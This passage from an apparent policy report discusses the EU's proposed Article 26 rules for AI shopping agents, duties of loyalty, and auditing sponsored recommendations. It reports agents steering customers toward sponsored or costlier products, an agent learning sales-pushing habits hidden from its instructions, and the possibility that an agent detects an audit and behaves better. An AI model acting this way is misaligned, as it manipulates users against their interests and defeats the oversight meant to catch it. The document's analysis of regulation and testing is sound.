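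The phrase describes the problem well, but Article 26 would not address much of it. The article covers agents that can conclude contracts, even if the user approves each one, but it doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that recommends a sofa and leaves the customer to buy it. Since AI agents still place very few orders themselves, most of AI's current influence on shopping would probably fall outside the rule. Article 26 also excludes financial services, where bad advice has cost buyers the most, although other EU rules govern how firms sell those services.

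Some critics think the proposal relies too much on consumers protecting themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares the proposal's off switches for addictive features to cookie banners, which people click away without reading. Users may soon treat Article 26's confirmations the same way, approving every suggestion automatically, if an agent discloses a payment with each one.

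Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. That is about €30 per EU resident and includes the value of wasted time. The estimate covers the whole proposal, so it doesn't show how much harm AI sellers cause.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the current draft could change a lot. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (2026), by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, cites a timetable under which they would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

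### Should an agent have to be loyal to its user?

Article 26's rule on payments seems weaker than a duty of loyalty, which would require an agent to put its user's interests before those of the company that runs it or pays for it. Article 26 would let an agent recommend the worse of two flights as long as it mentioned the payment and the user agreed. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, nevertheless describes the rule as a duty of loyalty.

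The case for a duty of real loyalty is strongest for general assistants, because people ask them for advice on many subjects and may not think of them as sellers. There is also no rival agent to point out what they leave out. Boston advisers with a similar duty gave better advice, which also supports such a duty.

One objection is that sponsors help pay for free assistants. Legal 500 points out that under Article 26 an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to keep stopping to ask the user. A strict duty of loyalty would go further and might leave people who can't afford a subscription with a worse assistant or none. Loyalty is also hard to define when a choice is a matter of taste.

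It would be strange to require a shop's own agent to be loyal to the customer. A furniture shop's agent would then have to send customers to a cheaper shop down the road, which we don't expect of human staff. It seems more reasonable to require the agent to tell the truth, answer questions about drawbacks and not press people who have said no.

Companies also couldn't meet a duty of loyalty just by adding it to an agent's instructions. In most of the simulated flight tests, GPT-5.1 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often when told to act only in the customer's interest.

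Loyal agents would also need access to shops. In August 2026, a US appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. Legal 500 reports that the court treated the user who directs the agent as the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling makes it harder for shops to use computer-fraud law to keep out agents that work for buyers.

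### Separating advice from promotion

A less demanding rule would let companies show sponsored products but ban their agents from arguing for them. In the e-book experiment, most of the steering came from the agent's arguments rather than the order in which it showed the books, so this ban could remove most of the steering and still leave companies with advertising revenue. OpenAI already keeps the system that selects adverts separate from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies.

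The boundary would be hard to enforce, though. An agent can favor a sponsor without praising it, through the questions it asks or the products it leaves out. Chatbots can also raise spending without a sponsor, as ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini did in the clothing experiment. And the rule makes little sense for a shop's own agent, which is meant to promote the shop's products.

### Auditing what agents are told to sell

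Regulators could also inspect agents' sales instructions. This is easier than finding out what a manager told a human sales team, because the instructions are written down and every copy of the agent follows the same ones. An instruction to hide sponsorship would be strong evidence of bad intent.

But an agent can learn to push products without any such line in its instructions. Javo, for example, learned partly from which replies had come before progress towards a sale, so nobody could tell from its instructions which habits it had picked up. Companies would also object to showing competitors or officials how their agents sell, though a regulator could keep the details confidential.

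Testing what agents recommend avoids both problems. An auditor could run the same simulated customers through an agent twice, changing only which product earns the company money, and measure how much the recommendations change. Running 5,000 conversations in each version would cost about $600 at Javo's computing cost of $0.06 per conversation. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, far smaller than the effects in the steering experiments.

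Auditors would need the company's cooperation to switch the sponsor, and an agent that detected the test might behave better than usual. They could check for this by comparing the results with a sample of real conversations, or by sending mystery shoppers, as researchers did with human advisers in India and Boston.
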